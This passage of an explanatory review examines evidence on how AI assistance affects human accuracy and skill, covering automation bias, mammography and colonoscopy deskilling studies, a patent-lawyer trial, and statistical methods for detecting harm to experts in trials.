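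That difference may explain why Sonnet's help appeared useless overall. With its help, human accuracy fell by 26 points on one of those two sets, which had 300 factual questions, and rose by about one point across all the other questions. The fall in corrections is more convincing than the small change in the average because it appeared with both models and both kinds of assistance.

### When AI support improves the result

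Large trials in ordinary practice can find a benefit even if people often follow the tool's mistakes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reports on a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women. Screening with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, while the usual reading by two radiologists without AI caught 73.8%. The AI-supported group did not have more false alarms.

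This result is compatible with the laboratory studies because the tool made so many mistakes in those studies. The software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers in the set that Alberdi and colleagues assembled, and the AI had missed 14 of 40 in the 2026 pilot. Such experiments can estimate what happens when a tool is wrong, but the tool is wrong far more often in them than in practice. A drop of 32 points on the cancers the AI misses has little effect overall if the AI misses few cancers that the readers would have found.

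The Swedish trial compared two ways of running a screening programme, so it can't show whether AI made the best individual radiologists worse. A smaller experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, compared the same radiologists' readings with and without AI. It used mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and found that the radiologists were better at distinguishing women with cancer from those without it when they used AI.

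A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 in Hedges' g. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were more accurate than the AI alone, and to fall short of the AI when the AI was more accurate. Combinations also did worse on tasks that involved making decisions than on those that involved creating something.

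Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it. This doesn't contradict the results for the best mammogram readers, because their meta-analysis compared the average person in each experiment with the AI, and the strongest people can do worse with AI even when the average person improves. In the invented example, the stronger reader was more accurate than the tool and still did worse with it.

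In medicine, AI is now often more accurate than physicians. The trade publication Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone. A physician may still do better with the tool than without it, and a hospital may want physicians involved for other reasons. But the hospital can't assume that a physician's review will catch the AI's errors.

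How a tool presents its advice may affect how often people catch its mistakes. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant to help Los Angeles courts review debt claims when the person being sued doesn't respond. It checks each claim against legal requirements and highlights the passages in the case file that support its recommendation. In a randomised experiment with 66 law students, those using it were 6% more accurate and 26% faster than those without it. The gains were largest on requirements that took a long search through documents.

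Quotations from the file help people catch a wrong recommendation, because they can quickly check whether the quoted passage supports it. An explanation of the AI's reasoning gives them less to check against. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it to only 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Quotations, however, can't reveal a problem in a passage that the tool didn't quote.

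Warning people may help when the errors are large and visible. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience score educational videos, first alone and then with scores and comments from an AI system. The researchers told them to verify the AI's scores instead of copying them, and secretly altered some by at least two points on a five-point scale. For a random pair of one altered and one unaltered score, there was about a 77% chance that participants agreed less with the altered one. Where the AI's scores were unaltered, participants' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points with its help. But the researcher who set the correct scores had also consulted the AI's comments, which probably made its help look more useful than it was.

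Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before making their own judgment. Physicians did so too, especially when the recommendation came with an explanation. Telling people to think first may not be enough, though. Readers in the British mammography trial were told to examine each mammogram in the normal way before looking at the software's marks, but they didn't have to commit to an answer first.

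## Whether regular AI use erodes skill

Automation bias harms people's performance while they are using an AI tool. Regular use might also make them worse at working without it, which matters when the tool breaks down or when someone has to check its output.

Airline pilots faced this problem long before doctors and lawyers did, because autopilots do most of the flying on modern airliners. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 airline pilots as they flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience. Even highly trained people seem to lose a manual skill they rarely use. But long-haul pilots make fewer landings than short-haul pilots whether or not they use an autopilot, so the comparison is better evidence about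 lack of practice than about automation.

### Three reasons for doing worse without the tool

People who have been using AI may do worse without it because they have lost a skill, which is called deskilling. They may instead never have learned the skill, because the tool did the part of the work that teaches it. Or they may still have the skill but make less effort for a while after losing the tool.

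Researchers could let half of a group use AI for three months, then take it away for a month, and test everyone without AI at each stage.

| Cause | Group | Start | After three months | After a month without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | AI | 80 | 70 | 71 |
| | No AI | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Skill never learned | AI | 50 | 60 | 62 |
| | No AI | 50 | 70 | 72 |
| Less effort for a while | AI | 80 | 70 | 80 |
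| | No AI | 80 | 80 | 80 |

*Scores on tests without AI, using invented figures.*

A single test after three months can't show why the AI group is ten points behind, because each of the possible causes would produce the same gap.

To show deskilling, researchers have to test people who already have the skill before they use AI, then compare them with similar people who go without it, since scores can fall for other reasons. To show that AI prevents learning, they need people who are new to the skill and a control group that learns it without AI. To show a temporary drop in effort, they have to test people again later. A quick recovery without retraining suggests that people never lost the skill, although a lost skill can also come back with practice.

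### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

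*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that had joined a trial of software that marks suspected growths on the screen. The centres introduced the software in late 2021, and from then on it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with examinations done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

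Before the endoscopists began using the software, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, in examinations without it, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times as high as before (0.53 to 0.89). If exposure to AI caused the whole fall, the endoscopists were missing adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found one.

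The endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, before (0.062 per examination) as after (0.063). They found six cancers before and eight after. So any growths they were missing were probably mostly less dangerous, though the counts are too small to be sure.

### Why AI may not have caused the fall

A before-and-after study can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period. For example, fewer of the later patients may have had adenomas. They were slightly younger (a median of 59 years, compared with 62), which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men (45%, compared with 38%), which should raise it. The odds ratio is 0.73 without adjustment and 0.69 with it, so these recorded differences don't explain the fall.

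Unrecorded differences between the two groups of patients might explain the result. The adjustment used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, writes in the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that some differences between the groups probably remain.

One result fits that suspicion. Among patients with at least one adenoma, the endoscopists found an average of 1.9 both before and after. If they had been missing more adenomas, this average should have fallen a little, because they would have missed some in patients who had several. It could have stayed the same if fewer of the later patients had any adenomas at all. But the estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with a fall of about 0.3.

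The endoscopists also seem to have been busier after the software arrived. The study includes 795 examinations from before and 1,382 from after (648 without AI and 734 with it), an increase of 74% over periods of about the same length. The second figure would be higher still, but it leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre. Doctors who are short of time may search less carefully whether or not they have used AI. They do most of their searching while withdrawing the camera, so withdrawal times would help to show whether this happened, but Zhou points out that the study does not report them.

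The earlier group includes everyone the endoscopists examined, while the later one includes only patients they examined without AI, so the comparison is fair only if patients examined with and without AI were similar. Zhou notes that Budzyń and colleagues don't make clear whether patients went without AI purely by chance. *Augmentation or erosion* lists seasonal changes and longer-term trends as other possible causes. The study didn't include similar centres that had no AI during the same months, which would have provided a check on most of these explanations.

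Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that if the effect is real, randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of the software, because exposure to AI may have made the endoscopists in their control groups worse. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with software and 36.7% without. If exposure had lowered the unaided rate by six points in every trial, only two points of the eight-point difference would be a gain over endoscopists who had never used AI. Zhou finds the suggestion hard to support without knowing which trials used endoscopists who had already worked with AI.

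### Lost ability or lapsed attention

Even if AI caused the fall, endoscopists with decades of experience are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like within three months. They may have got used to waiting for the software's marks. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they had such software. This habit could lower detection on AI-free days and then disappear once endoscopists stopped using the software altogether.

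Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal about the study, call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and give more attention to other parts, such as making sure the camera sees the whole bowel surface. In their view, this becomes dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is unavailable or wrong. They recommend that doctors regularly work with the AI turned off.

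In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as generating a hypothesis and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

A Norwegian trial has since tested whether endoscopists do worse after they stop using the software (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Over 5,013 colonoscopies, 13 endoscopists each worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This measure includes polyps that aren't adenomas and doesn't require laboratory results.

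| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after AI compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

*Share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The odds ratios allow for differences between endoscopists but not between patients.*

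The software helped only the inexperienced endoscopists, and neither group was significantly better or worse after they stopped using it. For the experienced group, the interval corresponds to a final rate between about 23% and 31%, so a loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. Three of the six experienced endoscopists had lower rates at the end and three had higher ones.

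Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI in about half of their examinations, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. They suggest that deskilling may be temporary and fade after endoscopists stop using the software. This would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost ability. But the two results would also be consistent if AI had never caused the decline in Poland.

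The Norwegian trial counted larger polyps, so its results might not show whether endoscopists had begun to miss more small adenomas. It also had no control group, so growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill, especially among the beginners, who took well over a year on average to reach the last phase.

In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years and found that detection in examinations without AI did not decline. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) accepts that this makes deskilling less of a worry, but notes that in the same data, endoscopists found fewer large adenomas and less than half as many invasive cancers when they used the software. The letter suggests that the software may distract them with trivial growths. If so, the harm occurs while they use it, and testing them without it would not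 reveal the problem.

Early exposure to AI may even help trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of six endoscopists, and those who had trained with AI did better. With only six people, though, that group might have done better even without AI.

### Three months of AI among patent lawyers

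None of these researchers randomly assigned endoscopists to work with or without AI. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms to work with or without an AI writing assistant for three months. About two-thirds had the assistant. A patent's claims define exactly what it protects, so a small error, such as calling a part "essential", can accidentally narrow that protection.

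The lawyers drafted sections of patents for made-up inventions after about 10 days and again after about 90. Attorneys at another firm scored the drafts without knowing who had used AI. Drafts written with AI scored 0.34 standard deviations higher the first time and 0.38 higher the second. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained the most.

At the end, all the lawyers corrected a patent draft full of errors without AI. Those who had been using AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than those who had not, according to the newsletter The Signal. Among senior lawyers, with at least seven years' experience, the difference was 0.45. Junior lawyers showed no average gain. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that juniors who had used AI were more likely than other juniors to get high scores, but also more likely to get low ones. In Lichtenberg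 (2026), *The economist behind the 'China shock' tackles Gen Z's AI paradox*, Autor says AI narrows differences in performance but widens differences in skill.

Senior lawyers who had used AI for three months did not score lower than seniors who went without it, so the trial is evidence against rapid deskilling, but only for one skill. Lawyers who draft with AI spend much of their time checking and correcting its text, which is good practice for the final task. According to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the trial, AI had also generated the faulty draft. Lawyers who had used AI may have been more familiar with the kinds of mistakes it contained.

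The trial didn't test whether the lawyers could still draft a patent as well as before without AI. Drafting is the skill most likely to fade, because the AI had taken over part of it.

### How much the patent trial can show

The comparison between senior and junior lawyers rests on very few people. Park gives the number of juniors who did the unaided task as 24, of whom seven were in the control group. The other group sizes follow by subtraction. A rough 95% margin of error, in standard deviations, is

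$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_A} + \frac{1}{n_C}},$$

where $n_A$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of lawyers with and without AI. This assumes that scores vary equally in both groups and makes no adjustments.

| Lawyers who did the unaided task | With AI | Without AI | Reported difference | Rough margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62 | 29 | +0.32 | ±0.44 |
| Senior | 45 | 22 | +0.45 | ±0.51 |
| Junior | 17 | 7 | No average gain | ±0.88 |

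*Differences and margins in standard deviations. The margins are calculated from the group sizes.*

Averaging two graders' scores and adjusting for differences between firms would make the real margins somewhat smaller. Even so, a trial of this size could easily have missed a large gain or loss among juniors. It also can't establish that AI affected seniors and juniors differently. If the juniors' average difference was about zero, the two effects differ by 0.45, with a rough margin of ±1.0. Seven junior lawyers are too few to show how widely scores would have spread without AI, so the evidence that AI widened the spread is also weak.

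Nearly a third of the lawyers dropped out before the end. Of the 90 lawyers who had AI, 62 (69%) completed the unaided task, compared with 29 of the 43 (67%) who didn't have AI. The similar rates are reassuring, but different kinds of people may have left each group. For example, lawyers who disliked the tool may have left the AI group, while the busiest lawyers left the other.

A test before the trial would have helped reveal such differences. The plan in Autor (2025), *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, called for up to 350 participants to review drafts in both rounds. But according to Park, the lawyers did the unaided review only at the end. Without an earlier score, researchers can't tell whether any individual lawyer improved or got worse.

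Lichtenberg reports that Google conducted the trial and paid its direct costs, that six of the seven authors were Google employees, and that Autor was a visiting fellow there. Google also built the tool, and the participating firms draft patents for Google. Google's representatives described the paper as independent research by Autor.

Blind grading makes it less likely that this involvement biased the scores, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. But the lawyers knew whether they had the tool, and those who had it may have tried harder because an important client was testing its own product.

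Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that three months is too short to establish effects over a whole career. The trial ran from May 2025 to February 2026, and Google updated the tool several times during that period, so the results come from a mix of older versions.

### When AI gets in the way of learning

The best evidence that AI can stop skilled people from learning comes from programming. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 developers, more than half of whom had coded for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. A randomly chosen half could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

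Developers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01), which Shen and Tamkin describe as a 17% difference. They didn't finish the tasks significantly faster (p = 0.39), partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes using the chatbot. The score gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how.

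The AI group scored lower at every level of experience, so experience did not seem to protect people when the material was new. But these developers didn't lose anything they already knew. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a few weeks of using the library.

How the developers used AI may have mattered a great deal. Four who had the chatbot write all their code scored 39% on average, while seven who asked it only about concepts scored 65%. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) overstates this result when it summarises the trial by saying that AI lowered scores except when people used it for explanations. The developers chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked about concepts may already have been more interested in learning.

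A school experiment gives better evidence on this point because the researchers assigned the type of help at random. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that Bastani and colleagues compared two AI tools with ordinary practice among nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. An unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but students who had used it scored 17% worse on a later exam without AI. A tutor that guided students towards the answer raised practice scores by 127% and did not lower exam scores. At least for teenagers learning mathematics, the effect on skill depends on whether a tool supplies answers or helps students find them.

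Professionals can also do good work with AI without learning how to do it themselves. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a trial with 573 management consultants. They gave some of the consultants ChatGPT and trained them to use it for data-science tasks outside their expertise. This group did better than the control group on all three tasks, but the researchers found no evidence that it was better at answering technical questions afterwards without ChatGPT. The consultants may have learned nothing, though the trial doesn't show that they lost any skill.

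Other learners have benefited. In a randomised trial that Daniel Schwarcz describes in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, law students who used AI early in a legal assignment did better at later stages, even without it. The AI had helped them bring the legal materials together, which may have given them a better understanding. The support agents whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied also seemed to learn from their AI tool, since they stayed faster when it was unavailable.

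### Giving up after brief use

Using AI for only a few minutes can make people do worse without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of randomised trials with 1,222 people, using tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved people's performance while they had it, but when the researchers took it away after about ten minutes, those people did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

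Ten minutes is too short for adults to lose arithmetic or reading skills they have had since school. Reduced effort is a more likely explanation, and the higher rate of giving up supports it. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI leads people to expect immediate answers. Losing a helpful tool halfway through may also be annoying. The people without AI had spent the first ten minutes solving problems on their own, so they may have been better warmed up.

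If annoyance or a lack of warm-up explains the effects, they should pass quickly, but an expectation of immediate answers might grow with daily use. Liu and colleagues warn that the effects could accumulate, but trials of brief use can't show whether they do. The trials also didn't test professionals on their own work. An endoscopist who finds a colonoscopy harder without AI can't skip it as easily as a study participant can skip a question.

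### Which kinds of skill loss have randomised support

Randomised trials support two of the three ways in which AI could leave people worse at working alone. AI can stop people, including experienced programmers, from learning something new, but this depends on the tool and how people use it, as the results for the law students and for the mathematics students with a guided tutor show. People may also perform worse and give up sooner just after they lose access to AI, though it is unknown how long this lasts.

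No randomised trial described here has shown that AI makes experts lose a skill they have had for years. The Polish study is the most direct evidence, but a change in patients or workload could also explain the fall it found, and the Norwegian endoscopists showed no clear loss after they stopped using AI. The patent trial randomly assigned AI to practising professionals for months. When working without AI, the senior lawyers who had been given it did better than those who had not.

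The patent trial is not strong evidence that long-held skills are safe. The lawyers had AI for only three months, and the final test covered reviewing, which they had probably practised more because of AI. The pilots' results suggest that a skill fades when people rarely use it. As AI agents take over whole tasks, experts may go years without doing some of them by hand, and neither the colonoscopy studies nor the patent trial can show what would happen then.

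## Designing a study that can detect harm to experts

Researchers designed most trials of AI assistance to measure an average effect, which can be positive even when some people get worse. Suppose a job normally takes each of 100 people 100 minutes. With AI, 75 of them finish 20% sooner and 25 take 20% longer. The average time falls by 10%, to 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 120 = 90 minutes. If the 25 are a firm's most experienced staff, the firm may rely on this result and give them a tool that slows them down.

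The average also depends on whom the researchers recruit. Suppose a tool makes some people 20% slower and others 20% faster. If the slowed group is half the sample, the average change is zero. If it is three-quarters, the average is a 10% slowdown. Two trials of the same tool can therefore give different results about whether it helps, even if both were run correctly.

### A model that lets the effect vary

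A regression can allow the effect of AI to change with skill and also to differ from person to person. For task $i$ done by person $j$,

$$\log T_{ij} = \alpha + a_j + \gamma S_j + \delta \log \hat{T}_{ij} + (\beta + \theta S_j + b_j)\,A_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $T_{ij}$ | Time the person took on the task |
| $\alpha$ | Starting level shared by everyone |
| $a_j$ | How much slower or faster this person is than others of the same skill, without AI |
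| $S_j$ | Skill, measured before the trial, where 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above |
| $\gamma$ | How unaided time changes with skill |
| $\hat{T}_{ij}$ | Forecast of the time without AI, made before the coin flip |
| $\delta$ | How closely actual times follow the forecasts |
| $A_{ij}$ | 1 if AI was allowed on the task, 0 if not |
| $\beta$ | Effect of access for someone of average skill |
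| $\theta$ | How much that effect changes with each extra unit of skill |
| $b_j$ | How far this person's effect departs from what their skill predicts |
| $\varepsilon_{ij}$ | Everything else that affected the time |

Access to AI changes person $j$'s time by a proportion of $e^{\beta + \theta S_j + b_j} - 1$. Suppose $\beta$ is −0.12, $\theta$ is 0.15 and $b_j$ is zero. Someone of average skill takes about 11% less time with AI. Someone one standard deviation above average takes 3% longer, and someone two above takes 20% longer.

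The regression in METR's first trial had no $a_j$ or $b_j$. Leaving out $b_j$ makes a claim about experts in general look more certain than it is, because fifty tasks by one expert provide a lot of information about that expert but little about others.

In this model, the effect must also change by the same amount with each step in skill. If a tool harms only the top few people, a straight-line fit will underestimate the harm to them and wrongly show a small harm to others above average. Researchers who suspect this can fit a curve or estimate the effect for a top group separately, but they should decide where that group begins before they see the results.

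### Keeping small groups from giving extreme answers

Developers in METR's first trial did about 15 tasks each. Their times varied so much that an estimate of AI's effect on one developer had a standard error of around 30%. With that much noise, some developers will seem much faster with AI and others much slower, even if the tool affects everyone equally.

Partial pooling deals with this by treating people's effects as draws from a common bell curve. It pulls each person's raw estimate towards the value expected for someone of their skill:

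$$\text{pooled}_j = m_j + \lambda_j(\text{raw}_j - m_j), \qquad \lambda_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_j^2}.$$

Here $m_j = \beta + \theta S_j$ is the expected effect for person $j$, $\tau$ is the true spread of personal effects around it, and $s_j$ is the standard error of the person's raw estimate. A noisier estimate has a smaller $\lambda_j$ and is pulled more strongly toward $m_j$.

Suppose people of a certain skill save 10% on average, $\tau$ is 0.15, and one person's estimated saving from 15 tasks is 45%. Partial pooling reduces that estimate to about 18%. If the estimate came from 100 tasks, it would shrink only to about 33%.

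Becker and colleagues first reported a 25% speed-up for heavy Cursor users, based on a single developer. Pooling would also have pulled that estimate close to the overall average.

But partial pooling also shrinks estimates of real harm. If three experts out of 50 truly take twice as long with AI, their pooled estimates will show a much smaller slowdown. And a trial with only a dozen or so people can't estimate $\tau$ precisely, so the amount of pooling is uncertain too.

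Larger samples give a better idea of how much effects vary. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions. They measured error in points on a scale from 0 to 100 and pooled the individual effects. Error fell by an average of 0.47 points in the half of the radiologists who did better with AI and rose by an average of 0.36 points in the other half. These changes are small compared with the range of radiologists' errors without AI, which was about 6 to 14 points, but they could alter how a radiologist ranks among colleagues.

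The researchers also report an extremely small p-value for the difference between the halves, but it adds nothing because they had sorted the radiologists by the same effect they then compared. The size of the pooled effects is more informative.

### How many people a study needs

Differences between groups are harder to estimate than averages. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose $N$ people do one task each, half of them with AI, and half of each group are experts. If scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average effect compares two groups of $N/2$ people, and its standard error is

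$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The difference between the effect on experts and the effect on beginners involves four groups of $N/4$ people, so its standard error is

$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

In a study with equal numbers of experts and novices, the estimated difference in AI's effect between the two groups has twice the standard error of the estimated average effect. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times the sample needed to detect the average effect itself. If the difference is half as large, it takes sixteen times the sample.

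| Gain for beginners | Gain for experts | Average gain | Difference | Sample needed to detect the difference, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | The same |
| 50 | −10 | 20 | 60 | 0.44 times |

*The first three rows follow examples by Gelman, and the last applies the same formula.*

A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting a difference half that size. When the difference does reach significance, the estimate is on average more than three times too large. Gelman advises researchers in this position to accept the uncertainty instead of looking for significance.

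*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that studies testing whether an effect differs between groups plan for about four times the sample needed to detect the average effect. That is enough only if the difference between groups is at least as large as the average effect. The paper also recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI, which requires about 70% more people than the usual 0.05.

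Existing studies are far smaller than this. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies and found a median sample of 110. If each person does one task, a trial of that size can reliably detect an average effect of about half a standard deviation. The difference in effect between experts and beginners would have to exceed one standard deviation to be equally detectable.

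A full reversal, shown in the last row of the table, needs a smaller sample to detect than the average effect does, provided there are equal numbers of beginners and experts. If AI helps beginners by $g$ and harms experts by $h$, the average gain is $(g-h)/2$ and the difference between the groups is $g+h$, which is always more than twice the average. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* likewise bases its recommended sample sizes on whether an effect reverses, disappears or only weakens in the second group.

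To show harm, researchers need an estimate for experts alone that is clearly below zero. A difference between experts and beginners isn't enough, because experts can gain less than beginners and still gain, as in the table's first row. The estimate for experts uses only half the sample, so detecting an effect on them takes twice as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

Researchers also make a mistake when they conclude that AI helps beginners more than experts because separate tests found a significant benefit only for beginners. The effects could be identical, with a noisier estimate for experts. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends testing the difference directly. A study of harm needs that test to show whether the effect varies with skill, and it needs the estimate for experts to show whether AI harms them.

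Experts are usually scarce, which makes harm to them harder to detect. If only one participant in ten is an expert, detecting a difference between experts and non-experts takes nearly three times as many people as it would with equal groups. Researchers can recruit equal numbers of each and then reweight the average to match the real workforce.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that small trials should aim to describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour, rather than to test a hypothesis. In that study, false details from the AI about the laboratory equipment confused volunteers. Observations like this can reveal how a tool causes harm, which a p-value can't. But they don't show whether the confusion hindered volunteers more than the AI's good advice helped them, so they are most useful alongside an estimate of the overall effect.

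### More tasks for each person

Researchers can get more information from scarce experts by giving each of them many tasks and flipping a coin for each one. With $J$ people doing $n$ tasks each, the standard error of the average effect is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{J} + \frac{4\sigma^2}{Jn}},$$

where $\sigma$ is now the scatter in one person's task times after allowing for the forecasts. Extra tasks shrink the second part but not the first, because people's effects differ however well each one is measured.

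For a trial like METR's first, with 16 people, 15 tasks each, a scatter of about 0.6 in log time and a $\tau$ of 0.15, the standard error of the average effect is about 0.09. The standard error of the difference in effect between the more skilled and less skilled halves would be about 0.17. If AI cut the less skilled half's time by 20%, the more skilled half would have to take about 30% longer with AI for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

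If people do tasks both with and without AI, what they learn from the tool may help them on later tasks without it, or they may get out of practice. Either would distort the comparison. METR notes that assigning each person to one condition throughout gives less statistical power but prevents this spillover.

### Tests that can find a loss

A one-sided test for benefit can detect only an improvement with AI. Suppose experts take 12% longer with a tool, with a standard error of four percentage points. The one-sided test gives p = 0.999, and the researchers report no significant benefit, just as they would for a tool that had no effect. A two-sided test, which can detect a change in either direction, gives p = 0.003 and reveals the slowdown.

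One-sided tests need about 21% fewer people than two-sided tests for the same chance of detecting a benefit. They are reasonable when harm and no effect would lead to the same decision. For example, a safety team may only want to know whether a model makes a dangerous task easier, and a laboratory trial of AI help in biology used one-sided tests. But the result of a test for benefit alone is not evidence that AI did no harm.

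A two-sided test that finds no significant effect doesn't show that a tool is safe for experts, since the sample may be too small to detect harm. Researchers who want to show safety can use a non-inferiority test, in which they set a limit in advance, such as a 5% slowdown, and check whether the confidence interval for experts rules out anything worse. If the interval runs from 12% faster to 9% slower, the tool fails, even though the effect isn't significantly different from zero.

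### Measuring skill before assignment

Researchers need to measure skill before they assign anyone to use AI. If they rank people by their performance during the trial, the tool may already have changed the ranking. Experts who did much worse with AI could drop out of the top group, and the study would then understate the harm to experts.

The right skill to measure isn't obvious. In the X-ray study, years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools all failed to predict who would benefit. The radiologists' accuracy without AI was also a poor predictor. Yu and colleagues conclude that a hospital may have to test each radiologist with and without the tool.

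Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked people to teach themselves a technical subject with a language model or with traditional resources. People's ability to draw out, filter and check the model's answers predicted how much they gained from AI, but their prior knowledge and university grades did not. Those who were weak in these skills gained little or did worse. The participants stood in for workers early in their careers, so the result may not hold for experts. But it suggests that researchers could blame expertise for harm caused by poor skill with AI, for example if the senior participants in a trial had used AI less.

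A trial should therefore measure both skill at the job and skill with AI. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends measuring both before random assignment and, in trials with fewer than 500 people, randomizing within blocks of similar participants. Blocking prevents most of the best experts from landing in one group by chance.

### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean occurs even when experts are identified by their scores from before the trial. A fair study therefore compares experts who have AI with equally high-scoring experts who don't, because regression affects both groups equally.

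The problem returns if researchers use the same unaided work to measure both skill and benefit. In the X-ray study, benefit was a radiologist's error without AI minus their error with it. A radiologist who had an unlucky day without AI would appear both less skilled and more helped. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit this way, each extra point of unaided error seemed to add roughly 0.3 points of benefit. When they measured skill on one set of patients and benefit on another, the relationship was no longer distinguishable from zero.

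*Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments* (Abadie, Chingos and West, 2018) describes a subtler version. Researchers sometimes use the control group to estimate how background characteristics predict unaided performance, then group all participants by predicted score. But each control participant's result helps set their own prediction. Controls who did well by luck therefore get slightly inflated predictions and are more likely to be placed in the "skilled" group, where their results make the participants with AI look worse. The reverse happens in the low-scoring group, so a tool with no effect appears to help less skilled participants and harm skilled ones. The paper shows that predicting each control's score from the other controls, or repeatedly splitting the sample, largely solves this.

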